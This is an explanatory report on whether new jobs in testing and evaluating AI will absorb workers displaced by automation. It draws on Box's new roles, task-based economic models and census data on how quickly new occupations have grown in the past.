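# Will new jobs in testing and evaluating AI absorb displaced workers, and how fast will their skills shortages close?

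## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

Automation, the use of machines to do work that people did before, lowers the demand for some kinds of labour, which economists call the displacement effect. For more than a century people have argued over whether new kinds of work make up for the loss. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, trace one side of the argument to 1891, when the British economist David Schloss coined the phrase "theory of the Lump of Labour" for the belief, which he thought untenable, that there is only a fixed amount of work to go round. Autor and colleagues accept that the amount of work is not fixed, but point out that demand for labour can still fall when machines become the cheaper way to do the tasks that need doing.

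Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because it can write, program and handle office paperwork, which earlier machines mostly left to people. Some hope that people who lose work to AI will move into occupations that it creates. Testing AI systems and checking their output are common examples, because someone has to do this work and few people are yet qualified.

### The claim in its strongest form

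Spelled out, the hope is a chain of five steps:

1. AI takes over tasks, and employers need fewer people to do them.
2. The same technology creates occupations that did not exist before.
3. Because these occupations are new, few people have the skills, and employers cannot fill all their posts.
4. Training produces more qualified people, and the posts fill.
5. The displaced are among the people who train, and enough of them find work that automation leaves no lasting pool of unemployed.

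The claim links its first two steps, which makes it more than a general faith in progress. The software company Box argues in *AI isn’t just changing work. It’s creating it* that as AI systems act more on their own, the need for people to audit and oversee them "grows in parallel". If that is right, the more work AI takes over, the more work there is for people to check.

Box, which makes software for storing and managing documents and has more than 100,000 customers, also illustrates the claim. In June 2026 its chief executive, Aaron Levie, told the New York Times that AI had led the company to create 13 new types of role. The Star's *How 1 tech company created 13 new types of jobs* (2026), a reprint of that interview, lists AI architect, AI solutions manager and AI platform leader among the titles. The new roles also include "forward deployed engineers", who help customers that lack the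 technical knowledge to use AI, and "AI business automation engineers", who do the same for Box's own staff. PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn’t Exist Before AI* (2026) adds model evaluators, who are needed because AI models differ and someone has to choose between them. Levie said Box was hiring because customers need help with the AI it sells, and because its own use of AI has raised productivity enough to justify hires it could not justify before.

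This supports the second step at one firm, but it is much weaker evidence for the other steps. Thirteen is the number of job titles, and the company's whole workforce was due to grow from 2,900 at the start of 2026 to a little over 3,000 by early 2027, a rise of 3% to 4% that includes ordinary software engineers and marketing staff. Box says it has never made broad layoffs, so it has few displaced workers of its own to absorb. But its products automate tasks such as reviewing and approving contracts, and anyone who loses work to them will be employed by a customer, so the loss will not appear in a count of Box's staff.

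Levie said AI lets Box hire "one or two to do the work of 10" because the company can finally afford that work. Nobody at Box did the work before, so the result is one or two new jobs. At a firm that already employs ten people to do it, the same change could mean eight or nine fewer jobs. The Star also reports that growth in such roles is unlikely to make up for AI-related job cuts. Stephan Meier, a professor at Columbia Business School, said it was unclear whether the jobs would last and whether companies could find workers with the skills. Levie expects the jobs to last as long as AI keeps changing, since customers need help with each new model.

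### Displacement, new work and skills shortage

Displacement can happen without dismissals. An employer that stops replacing people who leave also reduces its demand for labour. This harms applicants who would otherwise have been hired, and layoff counts don't include them.

New work means job titles or human tasks that did not exist before. Autor and colleagues measure it by the titles newly added to the US Census Bureau's list of occupations, and they call the period in which a title was added its vintage. "Artificial Intelligence Specialist" has a 2000 vintage and "Cybersecurity analyst" a 2018 vintage. The Bureau adds a title only once enough people have written it on their census forms, so the list lags the labour market. Until the Bureau adds them, Box's 13 roles are candidates for new work. The US government's standard classification of occupations also lags, as the current version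 dates from 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has scheduled the next version for 2028, with the final structure due in 2027.

A skills shortage exists when employers want more qualified workers at the current wage than are available. The definition specifies the current wage because an employer who offers too little will struggle to hire even when qualified people are plentiful. A shortage can be severe even in a tiny occupation. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an occupation has 10,000 posts and 2,000 of them are empty. That is a severe shortage, but filling every empty post would employ only 2,000 people. After that, the occupation would absorb newcomers only as fast as it grew or its members left. A report of a shortage is therefore evidence for the third step of the claim, but almost no evidence for or against the fifth.

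### The kinds of testing and evaluation work

Testing and evaluation roles are jobs whose main task is to check whether software, an AI system or its output is correct, safe or fit for use. They cover at least five occupations with different employers, entry requirements and prospects, though people speak of them as one. People in other jobs also do a good deal of the same work.

Software testers are the longest-established group. They check ordinary programs for faults, often under the title of quality assurance (QA). Box, for example, has a vacancy for a "QA Engineer II" among its IT posts. Many testers now use AI tools to write or run the checks, but doing so does not put them in a new occupation, and AI may also displace some of them.

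Testing an AI system differs from testing a conventional program, which should give one right answer that the tester can write down in advance. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may give a different answer each time, and several may be acceptable. The engineer therefore has to decide what counts as a good answer, collect examples, build an automatic grader and rerun the test whenever the model changes. Engineers call these tests evaluations, or "evals". Box is advertising in Warsaw for a *Software Engineer III, Evaluation Platform*, to help build the system that runs daily evaluations of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. It is also advertising in California for a *Product Manager II, AI Evaluations*, who will test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and decide which of them power Box's agents and when to retire them, for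 a salary of $160,500 to $200,500. AI developers hire for this work too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is advertising for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* on the team that trains its agents.

Safety evaluators test whether a model can be made to do things it should never do, such as helping with a weapon, breaking into a computer network or deceiving its user. They have to think like an attacker, and knowledge of security or biology can matter as much as programming skill.

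An AI trainer, also called a data labeller or annotator, writes, grades or corrects the examples that developers use to train or evaluate models, often for pay by the hour or the task. It is the easiest of the five jobs to enter, and Box says QA analysts and subject experts could easily move into it. It may also be the least secure, because a model needs less grading on a task once it has learned it from its graders.

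The last group works in AI assurance, which covers measuring, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can trust them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that firms that build or use an AI system can do this themselves or pay an outside provider, partly for its independence. An auditor might test a model's performance or look for bias in its training data, and will probably need some mixture of machine learning, law and technical standards. Companies being audited also need their own staff to deal with auditors. Box, for example, is looking for an "ISO 42001 Compliance Manager", a title that refers to an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

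People also check AI output within ordinary jobs, such as when a lawyer reads a contract that AI drafted, a programmer reviews code that an agent wrote, or an accountant looks over the month's books. Review hours are the human time spent checking and correcting AI output per unit of output accepted. Statistics still count these workers under their existing job titles, and their review hours can multiply without any employer advertising a vacancy.

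Review can keep people in work only if it takes enough hours. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, imagine an AI system that closes a company's monthly books at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, with one reviewer able to catch the remaining errors of fifty such systems. They argue that the employer would then abolish the bookkeeper's role and keep a small team for exceptions. The ratio is hypothetical, not measured, but it shows a weakness in Box's phrase. If each system replaced one bookkeeper, checking would grow in parallel with automation but create only one job for every fifty lost.

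### Three tests of absorption

"Absorb" is vague. For the claim to be true in a sense that matters to displaced workers, the new work has to pass three tests.

For the claim to be true, there have to be enough jobs. Testing this means comparing the jobs created with the jobs lost over the same years and across the whole economy, because companies that sell AI may add jobs while their customers cut them. Testing roles would not have to employ everyone whom AI displaces, since some people will move to existing occupations or to new ones unrelated to testing, but they would have to employ a large share if testing is to be the main answer. Hours matter too, because a former full-time clerk who now grades chatbot answers for six hours a week counts as employed in the statistics but has lost most of their income.

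The jobs have to open soon enough for displaced workers to take them. A job that opens ten years after a layoff will probably go to someone else, even if it offsets the lost job in national statistics. How long a worker can wait depends on savings, unemployment benefit and age, so there is no single cut-off. Meier's question about permanence also matters here, because a worker who retrains for two years needs the occupation to last beyond the training.

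Displaced workers must also be able to get the new jobs. A lack of skills can prevent this, but location, pay and employers' hiring habits can be equally serious barriers. Box says that most of the roles emerging around AI require no data science training or engineering expertise, and describes routes into them, such as from compliance manager to AI governance specialist. But the evaluation jobs it advertises require technical skills. For the post in California, Box wants at least two years in product management, a grasp of statistics and enough Python and SQL (two programming languages) to build tests unaided. It also expects staff in the office three days a week. For the post in Warsaw, it wants at least four years of professional software development. A clerk whose contract reviews are now done by Box's software would not qualify for either job, though two advertisements prove little about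 a whole field.

Box lists experience in evaluating AI agents as only "nice to have" for the Warsaw engineer, and direct experience of model evaluation as preferred for the Californian manager. The company seems willing to let people learn evaluation on the job if they already have the older technical skills. On this evidence, the barrier for a displaced worker is several years of ordinary technical experience, which a short course in AI testing would not supply.

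### Three meanings of "how quickly"

Forecasts that a shortage will close "quickly" can refer to three lengths of time, and confusing them makes the claim sound stronger than it is.

Time to fill is the number of days from advertising a vacancy to filling it. Employers track it closely, and it partly reflects how hard they find it to hire, but it is a poor measure of whether a shortage is closing. If a firm fills its post in a month by hiring a tester away from a competitor, the competitor now has a vacancy and the economy has no more testers than before.

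How long it takes to train someone depends on what they already know. An experienced software engineer may learn to evaluate AI agents in weeks or months. Someone who can't program would first need years to build the engineer's background. An estimate of training time is therefore of little use without a description of the trainee.

The time an occupation takes to grow is usually the longest of the three, and it matters most for absorption. Employers have to create posts, colleges have to find teachers for a subject that few people know, and somebody has to settle what the job consists of. The UK government, for example, plans to convene a consortium for AI assurance, which in its first year will work on a voluntary code of ethics and other groundwork for a profession. The consortium will also help to draw up a framework of the skills the work requires, because nobody is yet sure what combination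 that is. A certification or registration scheme could follow. The government does not expect to be able to assess whether there are suitable courses for people who want to enter the field until the skills framework is complete.

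## Why would automation create new jobs?

For much of the twentieth century, standard economic models did not allow for machines taking over people's work. They described the whole economy with one formula, the production function, in which labour and capital (machines, buildings and software) combine to produce output. Better technology made labour or capital more productive. A later version separated high-skilled from low-skilled workers. *Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2021) points out that technology in this version could help one group more than the other but could never make either worse off in absolute terms. To study whether automation destroys more work than it creates, economists needed a model in which technology could destroy work.

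### Tasks, and who does them

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks. Running a warehouse, for example, means unloading lorries, shelving goods, packing orders and keeping accounts. Either labour or capital does each task, and firms choose whichever costs less for the same amount of work. The cheaper option may not be the more capable one. Some robots fold laundry more productively than people do, but they are expensive, and Susskind notes in a later essay, *What Will Remain for People to Do*, that it makes sense to keep paying a human cleaner.

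In this model, a task is automated when capital can do it more cheaply than workers can. The direct loss to workers is called the displacement effect. Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone monopoly AT&T replaced human operators with mechanical switching, city by city. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that the number of local operators fell by 50% to 80% within a decade.

Automation also increases demand for workers through the productivity effect. Firms automate to cut costs, so their output becomes cheaper, and customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. This raises demand for the tasks that people still do, including tasks in other industries.

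The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. The model ties all three effects together through the wage bill, the total that employers pay to workers:

wage bill = output × labour share

The productivity effect raises output. Displacement lowers the labour share, and reinstatement raises it.

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation displaces workers and so makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which makes it profitable to invent new tasks that use labour. Box describes a different mechanism, in which AI systems need people to oversee them. Acemoglu and Restrepo's mechanism is less comfortable, since labour has to become cheaper before anyone has a reason to invent the new tasks.

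### An example with ten tasks

To see how the effects combine, suppose an economy has ten tasks, each accounting for a tenth of the value of output. People do eight and machines do two, so the labour share is 80%. If output is 100, the wage bill is 80.

Machines then take over one of the eight human tasks, and output rises to 110. People are left with seven tasks, and the wage bill is 70% of 110, or 77. If output had stayed at 100, the wage bill would have been 70. So displacement reduced the wage bill by 10, and higher productivity added back 7.

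Next, someone invents a task that people do more cheaply than machines, and it replaces one of the old machine tasks. People again do eight tasks out of ten, so the wage bill is 80% of 110, or 88. Workers as a group now earn more than before the automation.

Without the new task, output would have had to reach about 114 (80 divided by 0.7) to keep the wage bill at 80. Automation can therefore raise the wage bill without new tasks, but only if the productivity gain is large. Workers fare worst when machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies". If output rose to just 102, for example, the wage bill would fall to about 71.

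The new task can be smaller than the one people lost. With output at 110, a labour share of 72.7% keeps the wage bill at 80, so a new human task worth 2.7% of output would be enough, which is about a quarter of the size of the lost task. If output rose by less than 10%, the new task would have to be bigger.

The wage bill measures total pay, not the number of jobs. Suppose the original 80 went to 80 workers earning 1 each. After the automation, a wage bill of 77 could mean 70 workers earning 1.1 each and ten without jobs, or all 80 earning about 0.96 each. The real outcome will probably be a mix of the two. For this reason, Susskind warns against looking for harm only in the number of jobs, since automation can also reduce their pay and quality.

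### What happened between 1947 and 2017

Nobody keeps a record of every task in an economy, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement and reinstatement from industry accounts. For each US industry, they take the change in labour's share of the value it produces and subtract the change they would expect from shifts in wages and the cost of capital. They interpret the remainder as a change in who does the tasks. If it falls over a five-year window, they count it as displacement, and if it rises, as reinstatement.

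By this method, displacement lowered demand for labour by about 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, and reinstatement offset this by raising it by about 0.47%. The wage bill per head of population grew by 2.5% a year. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the work, attributes most of that growth to strong productivity. Labour's share barely changed in manufacturing, services, construction or agriculture, and fell slightly in mining and transport.

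Between 1987 and 2017 the wage bill per head grew by only 1.33% a year, and it has hardly grown since 2000. Displacement sped up to about 0.70% a year, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement slowed to about 0.35%. Over thirty years, the gap between them reduced the demand for labour by roughly 10%. This explains less than a third of the slowdown in wage bill growth, and most of the rest came from slower productivity growth. If these estimates are right, the post-war decades were good for workers mainly because output grew fast, and new tasks mattered because they kept machines' share of that output from growing.

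These estimates are uncertain for several reasons. The remainder reflects automation and anything else that moves the labour share, such as a change in firms' power to set prices. An industry that automates ten tasks and creates nine is counted as having a small displacement, so the true flows in both directions are probably larger than the estimates. The method tracks industries rather than people, so even if the two effects balanced, it could not show whether displaced workers or their children got the new tasks. The data end in 2017, before AI could write a usable contract or program.

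The balance before 1987 may also have been luck. The model doesn't require reinstatement to keep up with displacement, and for thirty years afterwards it didn't. Autor and colleagues report that labour's share of US income has fallen by about six percentage points, or a tenth, since the early 2000s. They say this is hard to explain with models in which capital only gradually substitutes for labour.

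### Which technologies bring new work

The phrase "automation creates jobs" does not distinguish between technology that can take over an occupation's work (automation) and technology that can extend what the occupation produces (augmentation). This difference matters for AI. In a study published in 2024, Autor and his co-authors compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations, and classified the patents as automation, augmentation, both, or neither. *The race between automation and new work*, their article in Microeconomic Insights, reports that augmentation strongly predicted where new job titles appeared, and automation did not.

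Historically, new work arose alongside automation more than because of it. Automation and augmentation often reached the same occupation at the same time, which may be why people think one causes the other. The study also found that automation's damage to labour demand grew after 1980, while the boost from augmentation did not. It tentatively concludes that automation may be outpacing augmentation. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion from industry accounts, and it is more credible because the two methods are so different.

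Demand can also create new work. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in places that had none. Autor and colleagues compared counties that received a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not. The two groups had the same share of workers in new job titles in 1940, but by 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants. The difference was about twice as large in manufacturing. Almost all of the extra new work involved new technology. The effect is small, about one worker in 300, but the comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than the patent data. It also suggests that who pays for AI systems and what they want from them may matter as much for new jobs as what the systems can do.

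### Why new work pays, and why it starts with a shortage

Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks help workers because people, not machines, do them. Autor and colleagues explain why the tasks pay well. They argue that expertise commands a price only if it is both necessary and scarce. It is necessary if somebody will pay for a good or service that depends on it. Deep knowledge of an obscure hobby is scarce but earns nothing because no product depends on it, while sweeping a floor is necessary but not scarce, since nearly everyone can do it.

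New work meets both conditions, at least for a while. If a job is common enough to reach the census list, somebody must be paying for it, and while it is new, few people know how to do it. On this account, new occupations normally start with a skills shortage, which is why they pay extra.

The pay data fit this. Using US surveys from 2011 to 2023, Autor and colleagues compared the pay of workers in new job titles with that of workers in titles that already existed in 1970, holding constant their occupation, industry, county and personal characteristics. Titles that the Census Bureau added between 2000 and 2018 paid about 5% more. Those added between 1980 and 2000 paid 1% to 2% more, and those added in the 1970s paid slightly less. For new titles linked to technology, the pay premium was about 9% for the newest group, 4% for the middle group and zero for the oldest.

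The pay premium seems to fade as more people learn the work, but the data allow other readings. The comparison uses the same recent surveys for old and new job titles, so the newest titles may be better jobs that will stay better paid. The paper considers this less likely, because the same pattern appears in new work unrelated to technology. The data don't show whether older titles lost their premium because more people acquired the skill or because employers stopped needing it. Those outcomes would be very different for someone who retrained to get the job.

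Training more people to test AI fills vacancies, but it also removes the scarcity that made the jobs well paid. Employers could still hire large numbers of testers at ordinary wages. For new work to keep supporting wages in general, though, new kinds of expertise have to keep appearing as the old ones become common.

### Horses, and the argument that machines will take the new tasks too

In the early 1980s the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief expected computers and robots to affect people as tractors had affected horses. Between 1840 and 1900 the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold, to more than 21 million. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out, in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, that this happened while the telegraph was replacing the Pony Express and railways were replacing the stagecoach. For those sixty years, new technology seemed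 to be good for horses. The internal combustion engine then quickly reversed the trend.

The usual reply to comparing workers with horses is that horses could only pull and carry, while people can learn new and more complex tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also make this reply. Their 2018 model includes a possible "horse equilibrium", in which technology impoverishes workers, but the economy avoids it because new tasks keep appearing in which labour has the advantage.

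Susskind asks why the same process did not create new work for horses. Displaced horses became cheap, so the model implies that there was an incentive to invent new tasks for them. Nobody did, because by then machines could do anything useful that a horse could do, and no price was low enough to make horses worth using. People are far more versatile, and for now they do many things better than machines. But Susskind thinks that machines gradually take on more kinds of task, which he calls task encroachment, and that each advance makes people's position a little more like that of the horses.

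This weakens the forces that are supposed to make up for displacement. Technology can make workers more productive, but that helps them only while they remain the cheaper way to do the task, which traditional candle-makers no longer are. Rising incomes and entirely new products increase demand, but machines may be the cheaper way to meet it. Susskind points out that AT&T, the most valuable US company in 1964, had 758,611 employees, while Apple had 132,000 when it held that position in 2018. This comparison is suggestive at best, because a company's headcount leaves out its suppliers and everyone who makes a living from its products.

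Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, set the argument out formally. Every good in the model requires two tasks. Only "traditional" capital can do one of them, and either people or "advanced" capital can do the other. A delivery needs a van, for instance, and it also needs driving, which a person or a computer might do. More and better vans make driving more valuable, and this is the traditional case for optimism. Better driving software has the opposite effect on drivers. The labour share in the model is

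labour share = ψ × (1 − i)

where ψ is the part of spending that goes to the second kind of task and i is the fraction of those tasks that advanced capital performs. With ψ at one half, the value in Susskind's own simulation, people receive 40% of income when advanced capital does a fifth of the tasks and 5% when it does nine-tenths. Advanced capital keeps improving and its owners keep investing in more of it, so i rises towards 1 and wages fall towards zero.

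That result depends on the model's assumptions that the range of goods and tasks is fixed, people never become more productive, and the stock of traditional capital does not grow. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, by contrast, new tasks protect workers.

### Do people keep the advantage in new tasks?

Both sides accept that automation can do harm and that new tasks will appear, but they disagree about who will do those tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in each new task when it arrives. Susskind thinks this has been true so far but is not guaranteed to remain true.

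The ten-task example shows how much depends on who does the new tasks. Suppose that in every round machines take over one more human task, output grows by 10%, and a new task appears. People do the new task in one version of the example, and machines do it in the other.

| Rounds of automation | Output | Wage bill if people do the new tasks | Wage bill if machines do the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
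| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 110 | 88 | 77 |
| 2 | 121 | 97 | 73 |
| 4 | 146 | 117 | 59 |
| 7 | 195 | 156 | 19 |
| 8 | 214 | 171 | 0 |

The economy is equally rich in both versions. In the last column, the productivity effect also becomes less able to make up the loss. When people go from eight tasks to seven, output has to grow by 14% to keep the wage bill level, but when they go from two to one, it has to double. This is what Susskind means when he says the forces that help workers are weakening, and it explains why he expects demand for labour to wither slowly rather than collapse suddenly. In an April 2026 lecture, *A World Without Work*, he called that outcome possible but not inevitable.

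A forecast of no work for people is probably too pessimistic. In his later essay, Susskind grants that people would still have tasks to do even if machines were better at all of them. Countries trade on the same principle, called comparative advantage. The United States might be more productive than Vietnam at making both robots and rice, and still do better to make robots and buy rice. Machines would likewise specialise in whatever they do best by the widest margin and leave the rest to people. Some customers will also prefer a human, as chess fans still do, and society may require a person to make certain moral decisions. But these reasons don't establish how much work would remain or whether anyone could live on the wage.

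Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson give a reason to think people will keep the advantage for some time. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length, they argue that a tool has to be almost flawless to work alone but can help an expert even if it has plenty of faults. Because AI makes unpredictable mistakes, they expect it to be better at collaborating with people than at replacing them in most cases. They also worry that business habits and incentives will favour replacement anyway, and note that US corporate tax treats spending on machinery more generously than spending on training.

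Their argument applies directly to testing and evaluation, because AI needs checking when it is unreliable. It also implies that these jobs depend on a fault AI developers are trying to fix, and it leaves open whether AI will take over the checking.

History can't settle the dispute, partly because economists measure new work with lists of job titles, which cover only the new tasks that people ended up doing. A task that machines did from the start would never have appeared on a census form. The number of new titles could therefore stay high while people did a shrinking share of all new tasks, and the first sign of this would be a fall in the share of income that goes to workers.

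## How many people did new occupations employ in the past, and how soon?

Using lists of job titles, Autor, Chin and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that were new since 1940. Among professionals the share was 74%. When the same economists later looked at what workers had written on survey forms, they found far fewer people in new work, at least for the decades since 1970.

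### Estimating from lists of job titles

The Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Its staff sort the answers into a few hundred occupations using an index of about 35,000 job titles, which the Bureau updates roughly every ten years. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and marked the titles that appeared for the first time, leaving out those that the Bureau had only renamed or reformatted.

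The index gives no numbers of workers. The public census files don't help either, because they contain only the broad occupation and leave out the worker's own description. Lin (2009), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, got round this with an assumption that later researchers adopted. If 5% of the titles in an occupation are new, the method assumes that 5% of its workers hold them:

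workers in new titles = workers in the occupation × (new titles ÷ all titles)

If workers were spread evenly across titles, an occupation with 100,000 workers and 200 titles, ten of them new, would have 5,000 people in new work. The 60% estimate is based on the same assumption.

The method assumes that every title in an occupation has the same number of workers, whether thousands of people hold it or a few dozen. In 2000, 29 of the 30 titles for "network systems and data communication analysts" were new, including chat room host, so the method counts 97% of that occupation's workers as doing new work. It counts them as soon as the titles enter the index, although employment in a new kind of job probably grows slowly and may later shrink. The 60% estimate allows for titles that the Bureau has deleted, but a title that almost nobody uses any more can stay in the index and still count in full.

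Lin tested the assumption on a 1971 survey in which officials had recorded each worker's detailed title. Most of the new titles on Lin's list for 1977 had no workers in the survey, or almost none, partly because the survey came six years before the list. Lin still accepted that the method overstates total employment in new work if new titles have fewer workers than old ones. This mattered less for Lin's own question of why some cities attract more new work than others.

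Deciding which titles are new is also hard. Lin excluded 310 apparent additions to the 1991 list because they were old titles with new names or codes, and counted 830 new titles. A different way of compiling the 1991 list produced only 89 new titles. For 2000, the two methods gave 840 and 814. Titles that the Bureau splits are harder to classify than titles it renames. By 2000 it had divided "ironworker" into specialities such as "ironworker, rebar", so a rebar ironworker now counts as doing new work, although people had been setting steel bars in concrete for about a century.

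The count also misses people who do new work under an old title, such as someone who now evaluates AI agents but still writes "software tester" on the form.

### Counting from what workers wrote

For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues used the confidential answers of 18.4 million workers in the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey, for 2011 and 2014 to 2023. A program matched each person's job description to the most similar title in the index within the same occupation. The researchers counted a person as doing new work if that title had entered the index since 1970.

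On this count, 18.3% of workers held new titles. Lin's method, applied to the same titles, gives 32.8%. The gap was widest in sales, where 45% of titles were new but only 7% of workers held one. The two methods agreed almost exactly for technicians, at 39%. In health services, 43% of titles were new but 54% of workers held one. Title counts are therefore a fair guide to which parts of the economy have new work, but a poor guide to how much.

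The direct count is probably too low. The researchers treated doubtful matches and very general titles as old work. The latest index they could use was from 2018, so the count also misses newer occupations, including most of those people now associate with AI.

Nobody can repeat the count back to 1940 with these data, because the Census Bureau revised its occupation codes too heavily between 1970 and 1980. If the 60% estimate is too high by the same proportion, the true share is about a third. That correction is probably too large, because much of the error comes from assigning new titles their full workforce immediately, and titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had decades to reach full size. The true share is probably between a third and 60%.

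Only some new work comes from new technology. Autor and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o sort the new titles, and it linked 55% of them, such as wind turbine erector and database administrator, to technology. But people with those titles made up only 6.0% of all workers, a third of everyone in new work. The other two-thirds had jobs such as conference planner or drama therapist, which owe more to changes in tastes, incomes and population. Testing AI systems belongs in the technology-linked group.

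In 2018, US employment was equivalent to about 161 million full-time workers. If 18.3% of them had moved into new titles over 48 years, that would be about six million people a decade, about two million of them in titles linked to technology. These rough averages leave out jobs that appeared and vanished in between. Still, two million a decade is a useful yardstick for forecasts about AI testing, because it covers every technology-linked occupation that appeared in the period and lasted, from computing to wind power.

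### The share in each period

An average over half a century could hide decades in which new work grew much faster. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, used the data behind the 60% estimate to calculate the share of employment in job titles that the Census Bureau had added in the preceding period. Both work at micro1, which sells the kind of human data work that AI trainers do, so they have a commercial interest in finding that technology creates jobs. That interest matters little for these shares, which are arithmetic on existing data.

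The table sets their figures beside Lin's and beside the counts from written answers.

| Workers counted in | Titles added in | Census index, title counts | Lin, title counts | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1930s | 9.7% | – | 2.2% |
| 1950 | 1940s | 26.7% | – | 4.9% |
| 1980 | 1965–77 | – | 8.5% | – |
| 1990 | 1980s | 3.8% | 8.2% | – |
| 2000 | 1990s | 11.4% | 4.4% | – |
| 2018 | 2000–18 | 9.9% | – | – |
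| 2011–23 | 1970–2018 | 32.8% | – | 18.3% |

New work trebles during the 1990s in the series based on the census index but almost halves in Lin's, which is higher for 1990 and much lower for 2000. The two differ partly because Lin used a Labor Department dictionary of occupations for 1980 and 1990 and the census index only for 2000. His 1990 figure also covers titles from a longer period, 1977 to 1991.

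Autor and colleagues believe that the Census Bureau added few titles to its index in 1990 because it had other priorities, not because little new work had appeared. Some titles from the 1980s probably entered the index only in 2000, which would make the 3.8% for 1990 too low and the 11.4% for 2000 too high. The average of the two, between 7% and 8%, is a safer estimate for a decade than either. The 9.9% for 2018 covers 18 years, so the share per decade is lower. The 26.7% for 1950 partly reflects a reorganisation of the index.

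The written answers for 1940 and 1950 come from 1.8 million people whom researchers could find in both censuses, so they don't represent the whole workforce exactly. But the gap between 26.7% and 4.9% is far too large to result from that alone. According to the direct evidence, new titles from a single decade employed between 2% and 5% of workers by the end of that decade.

### How long new work takes to grow

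In the same linked records, titles from the 1930s employed 2.2% of these people in 1940 and about 2.6% in 1950, so those titles grew only slightly in their second decade. The 1950 figure is the 7.5% who held a title that had appeared since 1930, minus the 4.9% who held one that had appeared since 1940. The comparison is rough because it follows the same people as they age and leaves out anyone who started work after 1940, so growth in the whole workforce may have been different.

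Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, looked much further back by tracking technologies instead of job titles, a method they had described in an earlier draft, *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025). They searched US patents for two-word phrases, such as "semiconductor laser", that appeared in at least 100 patents but were not in common use in English before 1930. They kept the phrases that led to a technology page on Wikipedia. They dated each technology's emergence to the first year in which at least 100 patents had mentioned it and that number would double within five years. They then looked for the phrases in 300 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2023.

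The final version covers 6,259 technologies. NBER's summary of the research, *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), reports that a technology's presence in the labour market peaks 35 years after it emerges. In the earlier draft, the average technology accounted for 0.2% of the advertisements in the study when it was new and 1.8% at its peak, then declined slowly. New technologies also reach less dense places later. The most common age of a technology in job advertisements was 34 years in the densest 1% of US cities and 48 years in the less dense half of the country.

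These figures describe jobs that involve a technology, a wider group than new occupations. A nursing job whose advertisement mentions a particular scanner would count. They also measure advertisements rather than employment.

The study's advertisements cover only 14 years, so its 80-year curve combines technologies of different ages. Those that were 35 years old in the advertisements had emerged between 1975 and 1988, so the peak might reflect an unusually useful generation of inventions rather than a normal life cycle. Separate analyses of 2010–2015 and 2016–2023 gave similar results. If one generation had caused the peak, it should have moved to a later age in the second period. The results therefore count against that explanation, though the two periods are close together.

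If AI followed the same course, its footprint would peak in the 2050s. Esposito and Zhang date the start of generative AI to February 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, which would put the peak 35 years later, in 2054. AI may well be faster. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45% of employed American adults were using generative AI for their jobs. Computers took until 1993, 16 years after the first mass-market PCs, to reach 46% of workers. But creating jobs around a tool takes much longer than starting to use it, and even if AI took half as long to peak, that would not happen until about 2036.

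Hassan and colleagues also found that 57% of the jobs involving a new technology require a college degree when it emerges, and 34% do after 80 years. The share falls by an average of just under three percentage points a decade, which is far too slow to help a displaced worker without a degree. The decline could happen because the technology becomes easier to use or because knowledge of it spreads, but the data can't separate these causes.

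Few of the advertisements had usable information on degrees, so the researchers based the college share on the share of graduates in each occupation in 2010. Every advertisement for a paralegal therefore counts as 45% college work, and every one for a judge as 98%. The fall from 57% to 34% shows technologies spreading into occupations with fewer graduates. It would not reflect an employer dropping a degree requirement for the same job.

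The study counted 25 to 30 new technologies a year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. Most evidence on new work in the computer age therefore comes from a time when technologies were appearing unusually fast. That period may be a better guide to the AI years than the 1950s, or the average decade may create less new work than the recent record suggests.

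### New firms in the computing era

New activity also shows up in new employers. Esposito and Zhang used Census Bureau records of payroll jobs by firm age to divide US firms into those that had employees before 1978 and those that first hired in 1978 or later. They followed both groups through two decades in which computers spread across the economy.

The newer group grew from 2.6 million jobs in 1978 to 45.7 million in 1998, when it held 42% of all payroll jobs. The older group lost 5.7 million jobs over the same years. Firms that started in a given year together still had about 80% of their original number of jobs five years later, even after counting the jobs lost at firms that had closed.

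Much of this pattern would appear in any period. After 1977 the older group lost firms every year and could not gain any, while the newer group took in every business that Americans started for two decades. A restaurant that opened in 1985 counts towards the 42% just as a software company does. Esposito and Zhang note that new firms can employ people in familiar occupations, and that the history of new firms does not by itself identify an effect of technology. They give no matching figure for the 20 years before 1978, so there is no way to tell how much of the 42% was related to computers.

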